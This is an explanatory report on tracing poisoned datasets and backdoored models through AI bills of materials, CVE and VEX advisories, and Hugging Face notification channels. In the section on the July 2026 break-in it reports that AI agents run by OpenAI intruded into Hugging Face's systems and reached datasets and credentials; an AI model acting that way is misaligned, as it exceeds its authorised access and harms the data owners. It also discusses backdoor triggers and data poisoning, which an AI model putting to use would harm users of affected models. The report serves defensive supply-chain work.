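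Such an SBOM can fail to show that a product is affected by a flaw in training data. The guidance applies to AI software but adds no fields for it. It defines a dependency as a component that is "necessary for the operation" of another, and it lets authors leave out files that aren't code. A trained model runs without its training data, so the company with the support chatbot could meet every minimum element without listing the poisoned web collection. It could then search its SBOM for the collection, find nothing and wrongly conclude that it was safe.

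Friedman and Leiserson (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*, mention more than 24 products that signed up for a CISA showcase in 2024, and a tracker with 88 SBOM-related standards and regulations. Neither number shows how many companies search their SBOMs when an advisory appears, which is harder to count. A supplier may produce an SBOM because a customer's contract requires it, and the customer may file it unread. CISA considers SBOM tools far more capable than in 2021, but Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues (2025), in *TAIBOM*, still called the lack of mature tools for producing and using SBOMs a significant gap. A publisher who issues an advisory shouldn't assume that everyone with an SBOM will check it.

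### What the G7 list adds

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, which brings together the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries, published its own minimum elements for an "SBOM for AI" on 12 May 2026. They come on top of the ordinary SBOM elements, and there are 50 of them in seven clusters:

| Cluster | Elements | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Author and date of the SBOM, dependency relationships |
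| System level properties | 9 | Components, data flow, intended application |
| Models | 13 | Identifier, version, hash, description |
| Dataset properties | 10 | Identifier, hash, provenance |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Software and hardware needed to run the system |
| Security properties | 4 | Security controls, vulnerability referencing |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Robustness, uptime |

The G7 group's minimum elements are voluntary, despite the name. Friedman and Leiserson argue that a list its authors call "not mandatory" can't serve as a baseline, and that some elements, such as security controls, are too open-ended for different organisations to fill in consistently. They also fault the group for developing the list without industry and independent experts, who helped the US government develop the first SBOM baseline.

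Several elements would still help with warnings. The model identifier should include at least one identifier that software can look up, such as a package URL, and the model hash can cover the weights file. Each dataset has an identifier (such as a web address), a hash, and a provenance element that covers where the data came from and how people collected, cleaned and labelled it. An operator with all of these could check a notice about a dataset directly against the AI-BOM.

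However, the dataset cluster has no element for the version or the hash algorithm, although the models cluster has both. The version would matter a lot for LAION's data, since the original list contains the illegal links and the cleaned releases are meant to exclude them. An author can put the version in the identifier, but some won't think of it. Friedman and Leiserson include a version or date in their shorter list of dataset fields. They also warn that very large or scattered collections are difficult to hash.

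The list's most serious weakness for tracing is that it puts a model's parent in the "Model description" element, along with the model's capabilities and limitations. *G7 SBOM for AI* (2026), an unofficial version of the list for software tools, defines this element as free text. One publisher might write the parent's exact name and version, and another might write "based on our partner's latest model". A person could identify the parent from the first description, but software would have trouble telling it from a rival model mentioned for comparison.

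A better option for authors is the dependency relationship in the metadata cluster, which can record that one component is "largely derived from" another. The G7 group describes it for modified copies of software, but it suits a fine-tuned model equally well. A lookup tool would still have to check both places, because authors may use either.

The vulnerability referencing element is meant to lead users to information about known flaws, but it can be just a static link to the provider's security page. Software can't tell from the link whether a model is affected, so someone has to read the page. This is a smaller problem than recording the parent model as free text, because any list of vulnerabilities inside an AI-BOM would soon be out of date, and an operator with a good identifier can search current advisories instead.

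Matches could also fail because the same element is defined in different ways. The G7 group says the "dataset dependency relationship" element lists the software used to make a dataset and can show which other dataset it came from. The unofficial version defines the element as the link between a model and its training data. A tool built on one definition would misread AI-BOMs written under the other.

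The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group states that an SBOM for AI "by itself is not sufficient" to make the supply chain more secure. It says the SBOM must also be connected to vulnerability scanners, security advisories and similar tools. ANSSI, the French agency that took part, similarly writes in *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026) that the benefits depend on combining the list with "the right tools".

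### How CycloneDX and SPDX record parents and data

The G7 list describes what to record but not how to write it in a file. For that, most authors use one of two formats, CycloneDX or SPDX. Zhang and colleagues date CycloneDX's fields for models and data to version 1.5, in June 2023, and SPDX's to version 3.0, in 2024. Both formats have a structured place for a model's parent and its training data:

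| | CycloneDX | SPDX 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A component of type "machine-learning-model" | An "AIPackage" |
| Dataset | A component of type "data" | A "DatasetPackage" |
| Parent model | An entry in the model's list of "ancestors" | A "descendantOf" relationship with the parent |
| Training dataset | An entry under "datasets" in the model card section | A "trainedOn" relationship with the dataset |

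With either format, software can trace a model to its parent and then to the parent's training data, if the author filled in these optional fields. Safronov and colleagues write that SPDX has no specific schema for datasets and that CycloneDX has no systematic way to tie a dataset to a particular model, but both criticisms are hard to reconcile with the fields in the table. Their better argument is that neither format verifies what authors enter.

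### A worked example

Suppose the company with the support chatbot has a complete AI-BOM. All the names here are invented. UniText is the university's web collection, Lab-7B is the laboratory's base model, and Helpdesk-7B is the version a stranger fine-tuned on customer conversations.

| Component | Version | Recorded relationships |
|---|---|---|
| SupportBot | 3.0 | Contains Helpdesk-7B |
| Helpdesk-7B | 1.0 | Derived from Lab-7B; trained on ChatLogs |
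| ChatLogs | 1.0 | None |
| Lab-7B | 2.0 | Trained on UniText |
| UniText | 2025-03 | None |

The university publishes an advisory that every release of UniText before 2025-09 contains planted documents. The company's software starts at SupportBot and follows the relationships to Helpdesk-7B, then to Lab-7B, then to UniText. The recorded release is older than 2025-09, so the software finds a match. The company can also see from the path that it should ask for a new Helpdesk-7B built on a retrained Lab-7B.

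Small omissions are enough to spoil the result:

| Change to the AI-BOM | What the lookup finds |
|---|---|
| No version for UniText | A possible match; the company has to ask the laboratory which release it used |
| UniText appears as "university web corpus", with no hash | Nothing, unless a person recognises the name |
| Lab-7B appears only in Helpdesk-7B's free-text description | Nothing automatically; a text search might find the parent, but its data would need a second lookup |
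| The laboratory withholds its training data and the AI-BOM records this | Unknown; the company knows whom to ask |
| The AI-BOM lists ChatLogs but omits Lab-7B and its data | Nothing, and no sign that anything is missing |

The last case is the worst because the AI-BOM lists a training dataset and so looks complete. Lookup software should report "no match" only if the AI-BOM's author has declared the lineage complete, and "unknown" otherwise. The software also has to follow the right relationships. A tool written for ordinary code might look only at what SupportBot contains and so stop at Helpdesk-7B, even with a perfect AI-BOM.

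### The same search by hand

In *Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance*, Wang, Norozi Iranzad and colleagues (2024) did a search like this without any such records. They looked for medical models affected by problems in popular datasets and found PLIP, a widely used model that links pathology images with text. Its makers had trained it partly on 32,000 images from LAION-5B. They then read papers and documentation and identified four models that relied on PLIP. Each downstream model took at least two hours to review, and the whole process took more than 60 hours.

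A match of this kind may be weak evidence of harm. LAION later found 2,236 suspect links in more than five billion entries. At that rate, a random selection of 32,000 entries would have about a 1% chance of including one, and the chance is probably lower for a selection of pathology images. The lookup was worth doing because the material is illegal, but it showed only that PLIP might be affected.

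PLIP's makers also used posts from Twitter, which later changed its rules on data use. The change could affect any dataset that contains Twitter posts, so someone checking for the problem would need to search by data source. The G7 list's provenance element could support such a search if authors described sources consistently.

To avoid repeating the manual work, Wang and colleagues proposed a "unified model record", a machine-readable file that lists a model's upstream models and datasets. Volunteers would maintain the records in a central index, much as they do for software packages, and companies could combine it with their private records. When someone flagged a model, the system would notify the owners of everything built on it, so operators wouldn't have to look anything up. However, they had published only a little over 50 records, so most attempts to trace a model's origins would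 fail at the first step. They also describe the notifications as a planned feature.

### How complete are AI-BOMs for real models?

In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman tested what an AI-BOM generated from existing documentation would contain. They collected records of 2.94 million models on Hugging Face and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. They then ran a free tool from OWASP, a software security non-profit. The tool generates a CycloneDX AI-BOM from a model's page and files and scores it out of 100.

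The tool sorts the fields into five categories. It multiplies the share of fields present in each category by that category's points, adds up the results and applies a penalty P:

score = P × Σ (fields present ÷ fields in the category) × points for the category

Two or three missing "critical" fields cost 10% of the score, and four or more cost 20%. Five or more missing "important" fields cost another 5%. The mean score was 54.31, made up as follows:

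| Category | Points available | Mean share of fields present | Mean points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% | 20.0 |
| Metadata | 20 | 40% | 8.0 |
| Basic component details | 20 | 81.75% | 16.4 |
| Model card | 30 | 19.51% | 5.9 |
| External references | 10 | 68.02% | 6.8 |

The points add up to 57.0, so penalties reduced scores by a little under 5% on average. The required fields, such as the format and serial number, always earned full marks, but they describe the AI-BOM file rather than the model. No AI-BOM scored below 46.6, even though three in five listed no training dataset. A middling score is therefore weak evidence of whether a lookup would work.

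Every AI-BOM had a package URL for the model, so an operator could nearly always match an advisory about that exact model. Only 39.35% had any information on datasets. That is still far more than the 7.1% of all Hugging Face models with a dataset tag, probably because people document popular models more carefully. Dataset information was also more common for models with a linked research paper (64.93%) than for those without one (35.35%).

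A lookup like the one for SupportBot also needs the link to the parent, and the study doesn't report how often that link is given. If 60% of fine-tuned models had a named parent and 39% of those parents had a named dataset, about 23% of searches could trace a fine-tuned model to its parent's data, assuming the two rates are independent. The true success rate would be lower, because a dataset entry on Hugging Face is normally just a name, without a version or hash, and may cover only part of the training data.

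The score also measures only whether a field is filled in, not whether its content is true or useful. Nearly all the AI-BOMs had a description of the model, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions went beyond placeholder text. A publisher who names the wrong dataset, or one dataset out of ten, gets the same credit as one who lists them all correctly. Erfan and colleagues checked 100 AI-BOMs by hand, but only to confirm that they had recorded the tool's scores properly.

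Some gaps may come from the tool rather than the publishers. The tool found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models, which is hard to believe because many model cards describe what the model is for. The researchers acknowledge that the tool's extraction method could affect which fields appear. Better software might recover more information, but not a parent model or dataset that the publisher never mentioned.

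Commercial models are likely to have larger gaps. Friedman and Leiserson note that many of the biggest suppliers treat training data and lineage as trade secrets, so these fields will often be empty for the models most people use. They want suppliers to mark the gaps. They also suggest that customers and governments could first require suppliers to keep such records internally and answer questions about them. A supplier could then check its records for a flawed dataset and tell customers whether it was used, without revealing its other records. This would be enough for a warning, but customers would have to trust the supplier's answer.

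### Records made during training

A publisher can digitally sign an AI-BOM. The signature shows who issued it and that nobody has altered it since, but not that its contents are correct. The contents are more trustworthy if the system that trains the model generates the record itself, as an attestation of which files it used and what it produced.

*AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a prototype that does this. The user chooses an approved training procedure, which the platform runs in a managed container. The platform captures the required information, computes hashes and signs the AI-BOM. It also attaches an attestation in the format of in-toto, a framework for recording the steps in producing software. The AI-BOM therefore reflects what the platform observed, unlike one generated from a model card, which depends on what the publisher chose to write.

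To keep the record reliable, the system doesn't let users run their own code during training, because they could then bypass the checks or falsify the record. The prototype supports only classification and regression tasks in TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, and *AIBoMGen* presents it as a design to build on rather than a finished service. A laboratory that constantly changes its training code would find these limits hard to accept.

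Safronov and colleagues propose a broader system, TAIBOM, which links signed records of datasets, training code, settings, weights and the software that runs the model. If someone finds a flaw in a library used only for training, these records could show which models the library helped to produce. An SBOM of the running service would often miss this, because the service may no longer contain the library. The paper compares TAIBOM with CycloneDX and SPDX by what each is designed to do, so the comparison doesn't show how well TAIBOM works at scale.

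They also present TAIBOM as a way to detect poisoned data, but it can detect only some attacks. If someone alters a dataset after its owner has signed it, the hash changes and the check fails. In the invented case, the planted documents were already in UniText when the university released it, so TAIBOM would correctly certify that the laboratory had trained on the authentic collection, even though that collection was poisoned.

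The record would still be very useful once someone found the poison, because the laboratory could check the exact hash of its training data instead of relying on names and memory. Its customers could do the same if the laboratory shared the record. But an attestation covers only the training run that produced it, so the stranger's record for Helpdesk-7B would need to link to the laboratory's record for Lab-7B. The university's advisory would also have to include the hashes of the affected files, computed the same way as the laboratory's.

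## How is a warning about a model written and delivered?

An advisory with the right file hashes helps only if people's tools can read it and it is published where they will look. Software companies have a routine for this. A researcher reports a flaw privately to the supplier, an authorised organisation gives it a number, the supplier publishes a fix and lists the affected versions, and scanning tools alert anyone running one of them. This routine works well enough for flaws in the code around a model, but nearly every step needs some change when the flaw is in the weights or the training data.

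### Telling the supplier first

Under coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells the supplier before telling the public, and the two agree on a publication date, often about 90 days away. The supplier uses the time to prepare a fix that users can install on the day attackers learn about the flaw. Cattell and Ghosh (2024) note that the US Food and Drug Administration requires makers of medical devices to have such a process.

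With a poisoned dataset, it is less clear who the supplier is. In the invented case, the university can clean UniText, but only the laboratory can retrain Lab-7B, and only the stranger can redo Helpdesk-7B. The finder could tell all three in private. A popular base model has hundreds of fine-tunes, though, and a secret shared with hundreds of people, some of them anonymous, would soon leak. A workable compromise is to tell the publishers of the dataset and the main base models in private, and everyone else on the day of publication. (LAION's complaint was that Stanford skipped even the first of those messages.)

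The publication date is also harder to set. A laboratory may need months to retrain a base model, and the makers of fine-tunes can't start retraining theirs until it has finished. The advisory will therefore often appear before a fixed model is available.

Developers need the exact trigger to test a model for a backdoor, but publishing the trigger lets anyone use it against unrepaired models. The publisher could release a hash of the trigger instead. An operator could then hash every run of words in incoming requests that is the same length as the trigger and block any match, without knowing the phrase. A hash would protect a long random string, but attackers could recover a short ordinary phrase by hashing millions of guesses. A hash also wouldn't let developers check whether a fine-tuned model still has the backdoor.

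A report about a model's behaviour needs a different kind of evidence from a report about code. One crash can prove that a program has a bug, but one bad answer from a model proves little, because the same prompt may get a good answer next time. Cattell and Ghosh give this as one of two reasons why ordinary disclosure doesn't transfer directly to machine learning. The other is that bias and similar concerns go beyond what security teams usually handle.

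The report should therefore give the prompts, the number of attempts and the number of failures. Suppose the maker of a fine-tune repeats the test n times and sees no failures. The true failure rate p could still be as high as the value at which such a run of luck has a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Seeing no failures in 300 attempts shows only that the failure rate is probably below 1%. That might be acceptable if the flaw makes a chatbot occasionally rude, but not if it affects an agent that runs thousands of commands a day.

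### Does a flaw in a model get a CVE number?

A CVE number, such as CVE-2021-44228 for Log4Shell, lets researchers, suppliers and scanning tools refer to the same flaw. The CVE Program authorises several kinds of organisation, many of them software suppliers, to assign numbers within an agreed scope. The organisation with the most suitable scope gets the first chance to assign one. If the flaw is already public and that organisation refuses or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a higher-level organisation must decide whether the flaw qualifies and, if it does, have someone else assign the number.

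The CVE Program's current rules, the *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), took effect on 25 August. They mention artificial intelligence once, in a provision that forbids authorities to base a decision solely on the type of technology. A flaw in a model must still meet the general definition of a vulnerability, which is roughly a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The rules don't discuss weights or datasets, so the outcomes below are interpretations of the general provisions, not decisions the CVE Program has announced.

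| Flaw | Likely outcome | Provision |
|---|---|---|
| Library that loads model files unsafely | Number | An ordinary weakness in a product |
| Malware uploaded as a "model" | No number | General-purpose malicious code must not count |
| Backdoor planted in a legitimate model | The authority's choice | Products that someone has modified to be malicious may count |
| Poisoned dataset | Unclear | The same provision, if a dataset is a product |
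| Jailbreak | Usually no number | Getting past an inherently imperfect safeguard normally doesn't count |
| Bias, wrong labels, leaked test questions | No number | No security impact |
| Backdoor built into a model for research | No number | Flaws made for research or teaching must not get one |

So an authority may assign a number to a backdoored model but doesn't have to. Two other provisions favour assigning one. Authorities should publish a vulnerability and give it a number if people other than the supplier need to act on it, as with any backdoor in a widely used base model. They should also lean towards assigning a number when they can't reach a clear decision.

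More specific guidance has been slow to arrive. In January 2025 the CVE Board (2025), which oversees the programme, heard that a working group was drafting a position on AI flaws. By October the group had drafted a playbook covering unsafe model files and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. The group told the Board that most problems arise in applications that use models, not in the models. The minutes of that meeting don't mention poisoned datasets.

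The chip company NVIDIA similarly argues that a CVE for an individual model usually has the wrong scope, because the real vulnerability is in the framework or application that loads the weights. According to a summary of its argument on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, supply-chain security tools should handle tampered weights and poisoned datasets.

NVIDIA's argument is convincing for unsafe model files, since one change to the loading software can protect the users of every model. It is much weaker for a backdoor in the weights, which works just as well in a fully patched framework. The operator has to replace the backdoored weights, and supply-chain tools can't find them without an identifier to search for.

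In *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI*, the security company Palo Alto Networks points out that the CVE Program has traditionally covered vulnerabilities, not malicious components, and asks for a catalogue and identifiers that would cover backdoored models and poisoned datasets. *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) had already called for a global database of AI vulnerabilities, because existing databases were designed for static flaws in code.

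A new catalogue could include bias and wrong labels, which don't fit the CVE definition. But it would start with no users, whereas security tools already read CVE records. Some CVE records already concern AI. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used AI agents to sort CVE entries from 2021 to 2025 into supply-chain flaws, adversarial attacks and entries unrelated to AI. The simplest improvement would be for the CVE Program to confirm that weights and datasets count as products. A separate catalogue could then cover flaws unrelated to security.

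In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic received temporary authority to assign CVE numbers, but this doesn't change how anyone reports a flaw in a model. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the authority covers flaws the companies' models discover in certain software, and the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* likewise describes the role as one for researchers who find vulnerabilities.

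Assigning a CVE number doesn't oblige anyone to write to downstream users. Under the CVE rules, a numbering authority that isn't the supplier should make a reasonable effort to notify the supplier. A supplier that is itself a numbering authority must publish information about its flaws somewhere that needs no login, but people further downstream have to look for it.

### What counts as a version?

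Most advisories give the affected software as a range of versions. For Log4Shell, the range runs from 2.0-beta9 to 2.14.1, apart from a few older release lines that the developers repaired separately. In a simple case, a scanner only has to check whether

first affected version ≤ installed version < first fixed version

Hugging Face stores models in repositories managed by Git, which records every change. Each saved state, called a commit, has a hash instead of a version number. Hashes have no order, so an advisory can't use an inequality to specify which commits are affected. A scanner has to follow the repository's history and check whether the installed commit includes the change that introduced the flaw but not the change that fixed it. Correcting a typo on the model card also creates a new commit, even though the weights stay the same, so a good advisory lists the hashes of the affected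 weights files too.

This method stops working at the first fine-tune, because a fine-tune has its own repository with a separate history, and its base_model field gives the parent's name but not the commit. If the laboratory replaces Lab-7B's weights with clean ones on 1 September, a fine-tune that appeared in August must have come from the old weights, but one that appears in October could have come from either, because its maker may have downloaded the base months earlier.

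A CVE record can list a product's status as "unknown", and the status can stay that way permanently if people suspect a problem but nobody has investigated it. "Unknown" would be the accurate entry for many fine-tuned models, though their users would have to find out for themselves whether those models have the flaw.

Datasets made of links need download dates as well as version numbers. Two laboratories with the same version of LAION-5B can hold different images if they downloaded them in different months, because websites often delete and replace images.

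It is also unclear whether a base model and its fine-tunes should share one CVE number. Under the rules, products that are vulnerable because they share code must share a number, while products that don't share the code should get separate ones, as should products the authority isn't sure about. A fine-tune contains its parent's weights in altered form, which fits neither case well, and a popular model's descendants could need hundreds of separate numbers. One shared number would be much better for warnings, because a single search would find the base model and all its fine-tunes.

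### Advisories that software can read

Two machine-readable formats for advisories are common. OSV (Open Source Vulnerability) is designed for open-source packages. An OSV file names the package, the version or commit that introduced the flaw, and the one that fixed it. Because OSV accepts Git commits, it could describe a flaw in a Hugging Face repository without much trouble. CSAF (Common Security Advisory Framework) suits suppliers with many products. A CSAF file lists the products and versions, the status of each, and the available remedies, and customers' software can collect new files automatically.

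Both formats list affected products one by one, and neither has a field for "this model and everything fine-tuned from it". Either the publisher has to find and list those fine-tuned models, or the recipient's software has to combine the advisory with an AI bill of materials (AI-BOM) that records the model each one was fine-tuned from.

VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) covers the next step, in which someone states whether a flaw in a component affects a product that contains it. A VEX statement can be a CSAF file or use one of several other formats. It gives the product, the flaw and one of four statuses:

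| Status | Meaning for ordinary software | What the maker of Helpdesk-7B would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Not affected | Nobody can exploit the flaw in this product, for a stated reason | That the backdoor did not survive fine-tuning |
| Affected | Users should take the recommended action | That the backdoor works, or that nobody can rule it out |
| Fixed | This version contains the repair | That they repeated the fine-tuning on clean weights |
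| Under investigation | The supplier doesn't know yet | Only that Lab-7B is the parent |

The status "not affected" saves people the most work. The CVE Program's newsletter *CVE Announce* (2026) explains that a flaw in a component may have different effects on the products that include it, depending on how they use and configure it. For example, a product may contain a faulty library without calling the faulty part.

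The standard reasons for marking a product "not affected" don't fit model weights. These reasons are that the component or the vulnerable code isn't there, that the code never runs, that an attacker can't control it, or that a built-in protection stops the attack. A supplier can often confirm these by reading the code, but nobody can confirm that a backdoor is gone by reading a fine-tune's weights. If the fine-tune's maker knows the trigger, they can test for it and report the number of attempts. Otherwise they can leave the model "under investigation" indefinitely or mark it "affected" because of what it was built from. For a serious backdoor, "affected" is better because it comes with a recommended action.

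### Who can speak for a fine-tune?

Anyone can write a VEX statement, so readers have to decide whom to trust. The laboratory knows what was wrong with Lab-7B but not what the stranger did to it. The stranger knows how they made Helpdesk-7B, but may be an anonymous hobbyist who no longer reads messages. The company that runs SupportBot can speak only for its own product. If the company reliably blocks every request that contains the trigger, it can truthfully call SupportBot "not affected" even though Helpdesk-7B is still "affected".

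The CVE Program is testing a way to collect such statements in one place. In a pilot that began on 1 April 2026, suppliers can add their status to the CVE record of someone else's component. The CVE Board gave the example of Microsoft adding its status to a record for curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. People could then see the original flaw and its effect on a particular product together. However, the pilot is open only to suppliers that are CVE authorities, which excludes almost everyone who uploads a fine-tune.

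A hub or a security company could write statements for makers who don't respond. It could confirm a model's parent by comparing weights, test the trigger on the model, and publish the results. This would be practical for the most downloaded descendants, but probably not for thousands of obscure ones.

Software companies also struggle to match upstream flaws to downstream products. At a forum in July, Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat blamed inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers, and recommended including package URLs in software bills of materials (CVE Program, 2026). At the same forum, Daniel Larson of CISA described flaws in abandoned projects where it was unclear who should assign a CVE number. This problem is probably more common with models, since many people upload a fine-tune and never return to it. The forum reached no clear consensus on broader changes to the programme.

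### Ways to reach people on Hugging Face

Hugging Face has several channels that could carry a warning:

| Channel | Who gets the warning | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner warning | People who look at the flagged model's page | A scanner recognises the flaw in a file |
| Discussion thread | The model's owner, and others who follow the thread | Someone opens a thread on that model's page |
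| Gated access | Everyone who requested access, through their contact details | The publisher required requests before they downloaded |
| Webhook | Anyone who subscribed to changes in the model | The subscriber set up software to receive the message |

None of them automatically notifies the owners of descendant models.

Some scanner warnings come from outside companies, including Protect AI and JFrog. Nguyen and colleagues report that Protect AI had carried out four million scans across 1.4 million repositories by April 2025. That is good coverage for dangerous code in model files, but the scanners don't detect poisoned training data.

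Discussion threads can carry warnings about any kind of flaw, often before an official notice appears. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) describes a case in which attackers added cryptocurrency-mining software to a package from Ultralytics, which makes the YOLO image-recognition models. Developers noticed the discrepancy, worked out what had happened and shared remedies in public GitHub threads. Makers of other applications issued separate warnings when they found the mining software in their own products.

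Such warnings are easy to miss, however. The researchers collected more than 2.2 million discussions from Hugging Face and GitHub. Only about 1% contained an obvious term such as "vulnerability" or "CVE", but a trained classifier labeled 14% as being about security. The classifier makes mistakes, but the researchers also read 100 random posts without those terms and found that 18 were about security. The title of a warning thread should therefore include the word "security" and the CVE number if there is one.

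A publisher can also post a warning as a thread on the page of each descendant model. Hugging Face's software library lets a program find the models that list a particular model as their parent and open the threads. This is the closest a publisher can get to a direct warning without the site's help, though a hundred identical posts may look like spam.

Gated access reaches people whom no search of public records would find, such as a company that fine-tuned the model on a private server. But the publisher has to turn it on from the beginning, and it misses anyone who got the model from a mirror. Someone who fine-tunes a model can also set up a webhook in advance, which notifies them almost immediately when the parent model's files change. The notification doesn't explain the change, so the publisher should describe the flaw on the model's own page. A notice only on the publisher's website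 won't trigger the webhook.

Hugging Face could fill much of the gap itself. It already has the declared links between models and a way to notify each account. When a scanner flags a model, the site could message the owner of every model that declares it as a parent. For all 16,977 flagged models that Nguyen and colleagues studied, this would have taken about 419 messages. Sending them would take very little effort, though they would not reach the owners of undeclared descendants.

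Applications that load a model by name need a different kind of notice. For ordinary software packages, GitHub's Dependabot reads a project's list of dependencies and alerts the owner when one has a published flaw. Nguyen and colleagues found no mature equivalent for models. One difficulty is that developers usually write a model's name in their code, and a tool has to trace how the code uses it. The code may hand the name straight to a loading function, but it may also store it in a variable first, pass it through other functions, or choose between several models while running.

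Nguyen and colleagues suggest showing a warning, or requiring approval, when software tries to download a flagged model. Many frameworks use the same few download functions, so changing those functions would cover a large share of applications without anyone needing to know who runs them. But a warning in a server's logs could easily go unread, so for malicious files it would be safer to block the download until someone approves it.

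### The July 2026 break-in

The Record reported that AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's own systems in July 2026. Users had to ask whether the intruders had altered any of the public files they download.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, reported that the company had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (hosted applications). The intruders had gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company was still checking whether they had reached partner or customer data, and promised to contact any affected parties directly.

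Dubach (2026) summarises further details that emerged in August. Hugging Face had recovered about 17,600 actions that the agents took between 9 and 13 July. The agents had reached five customer datasets, a database and some source-code repositories. The company found that no unauthorised change to its software had shipped, but Dubach cautions that the agents may still have had permission to make changes.

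The first notice was prompt and clear, but "no evidence of tampering" is weaker than "not affected", particularly while an investigation continues. Users who had recorded the hash of a model's weights before 9 July could check whether the file had changed by comparing that hash with the current one. Those who first downloaded the model later have no earlier hash to compare. They can't fully rely on the hash Hugging Face displays, because an intruder with enough access could replace both the file and its hash. An independent, signed list of hashes for popular models would give these users a reliable hash to compare.

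If the agents had altered a popular model, Hugging Face would have had to reach everyone who downloaded it during those days, including people without an account, and a public notice would not have been enough.

### Flagged models that people still use

Nguyen and colleagues' study of flagged models provides the best evidence on where scanner warnings don't reach. It mainly concerns unsafe serialisation, which means saving a model in a file format, such as pickle, that lets an attacker hide instructions that run when someone loads the file.

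The researchers took the 16,977 models that Protect AI's public database had flagged by January 2026 for this and two related threats. They searched GitHub for the models' names and used Hugging Face's records to find fine-tunes and hosted applications:

| Where flagged models turned up | Number |
|---|---|
| Flagged models named in GitHub code | 3,757 (22.1%) |
| GitHub repositories that named them | 5,040 |
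| Separate references in the code | 21,313 |
| Software packages from repositories that named them | 185 |
| Flagged models with at least one fine-tune | 136 |
| Fine-tunes of flagged models | 419 |
| Hosted applications that referenced them | 1,239 |

Four flagged models account for 206 of the 419 fine-tunes. Ultralytics' YOLO11 had the most, with 100, and the other three had 50, 32 and 24. Four well-informed publishers could therefore have warned the makers of almost half the fine-tunes.

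The family with 24 children belongs to the sentiment classifier described earlier, which the study calls lxyuan/distilbert-student. Developers used it more than any other flagged model, apart from models meant for testing. Its name appeared 594 times across 449 repositories. One of those repositories belongs to Activepieces, a tool for automating office tasks, which uses the classifier in a plug-in and publishes ready-to-run copies of its software.

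Only four of the 24 children had moved to SafeTensors. The other 20 kept a format that can carry malicious code, but they don't necessarily contain any. When someone loads a model, trains it and saves the result, their software normally writes a new file from the numbers in memory and doesn't copy any hidden instructions from the old one. Several children did trigger scanner warnings, and most had not been scanned. The makers of the fine-tunes may need a warning most, because any malicious code in the parent's file could have run on their computers when they loaded it.

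Nguyen and colleagues analysed 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories to see how applications load flagged models, and found no code that checked a model's identity or integrity. In the frameworks where the flagged threats could apply, they found 553 places where the code loaded a model in a way that matched the model's flagged weakness. In 272 of these, the loading function had no safeguard against unsafe files, and in 261 the developer had left out or turned off an available safeguard. The other 20 involved code that runs when someone uses the model.

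The count of 261 may overstate the current danger. The researchers counted code that used PyTorch's loading function without mentioning its safeguard. PyTorch has turned that safeguard on by default since version 2.6, released in January 2025, so some of this code is safer than it looks if the developer has updated PyTorch.

The study also can't show that developers ignored warnings. It counts references at one point in time, so many may predate the scanner's warning, and it doesn't record who saw the warning. A name in a repository doesn't prove that anyone still runs the code. The most frequently named model, with 976 references in 350 repositories, was one that Hugging Face provides for automated tests. A flag also doesn't prove that an attacker could exploit the model, because scanners make mistakes, as the researchers acknowledge. However, they couldn't see private code or models named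 indirectly, so the true number of uses is probably higher.

Much of the missing evidence may already exist. GitHub repositories record when each line of code was added or removed, and a scanning company should know when it first flagged each model. A follow-up study could separate references that developers added after the flag from those already there. It could then measure what share of the older references developers removed within, say, 90 days of the flag, and compare this with the share for similar unflagged models. If developers removed 8% of references to flagged models and 6% of references to the others, the warnings would have increased removals by only about two percentage points.

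## Do warnings make people repair their software?

The number of repairs that follow a warning overstates its effect, because some people would have repaired their systems anyway. A better method is to warn a randomly chosen group of operators, leave another group unwarned for a while, and compare the two. If r₁ is the share of the warned group that makes the repair and r₀ is the share of the unwarned group, the effect of the warning is

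Δ = r₁ − r₀

and a sender needs 1/Δ warnings, on average, for each extra repair. Researchers have run this experiment several times on people who operate websites and servers, though apparently never on the owners of models.

### The Heartbleed experiment

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts web traffic. It let attackers read a server's memory, sometimes including its private encryption keys. The flaw became public on 7 April 2014 and made news around the world, but a scan on 24 April still found more than 200,000 vulnerable servers, excluding embedded devices. The researchers who ran the scan used WHOIS, the public register of internet addresses and domains, to find 4,648 contacts for reporting problems with the servers, and split them at random into two groups. They emailed the first group on 28 April with a list of its vulnerable machines and a link to a repair guide,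 and sent the second group the same email on 7 May.

Within a day, 20.6% of the first group had begun to patch, compared with 10.8% of the second. This is a generous measure, because it counts any operator that had repaired at least one machine on the list. After eight days the figures were 39.5% and 26.8%, a difference of 12.7 percentage points, or one extra operator for about every eight emails. The second group caught up after its own email, and both groups levelled off at around 57%. Because everyone eventually got the email, the experiment can't show how many of the extra repairs would have happened later without it.

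All seventeen operators who answered a survey had already known about Heartbleed and done some repair work. They usually said the machines still unrepaired were ones they didn't control or ones their own scans had missed. The most useful part of the warning email was therefore probably its list of vulnerable machines.

Operators were much worse at replacing certificates than at patching. A certificate is the file that proves a website's identity, and anyone whose private key might have leaked needed a new one as well as the patch. About 73% of the servers that were vulnerable two days after the announcement had a patch within a month, but only 10% of the vulnerable popular websites had replaced their certificates. Of those that did, 14% reused the old private key, which made the replacement useless.

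### How much a warning adds

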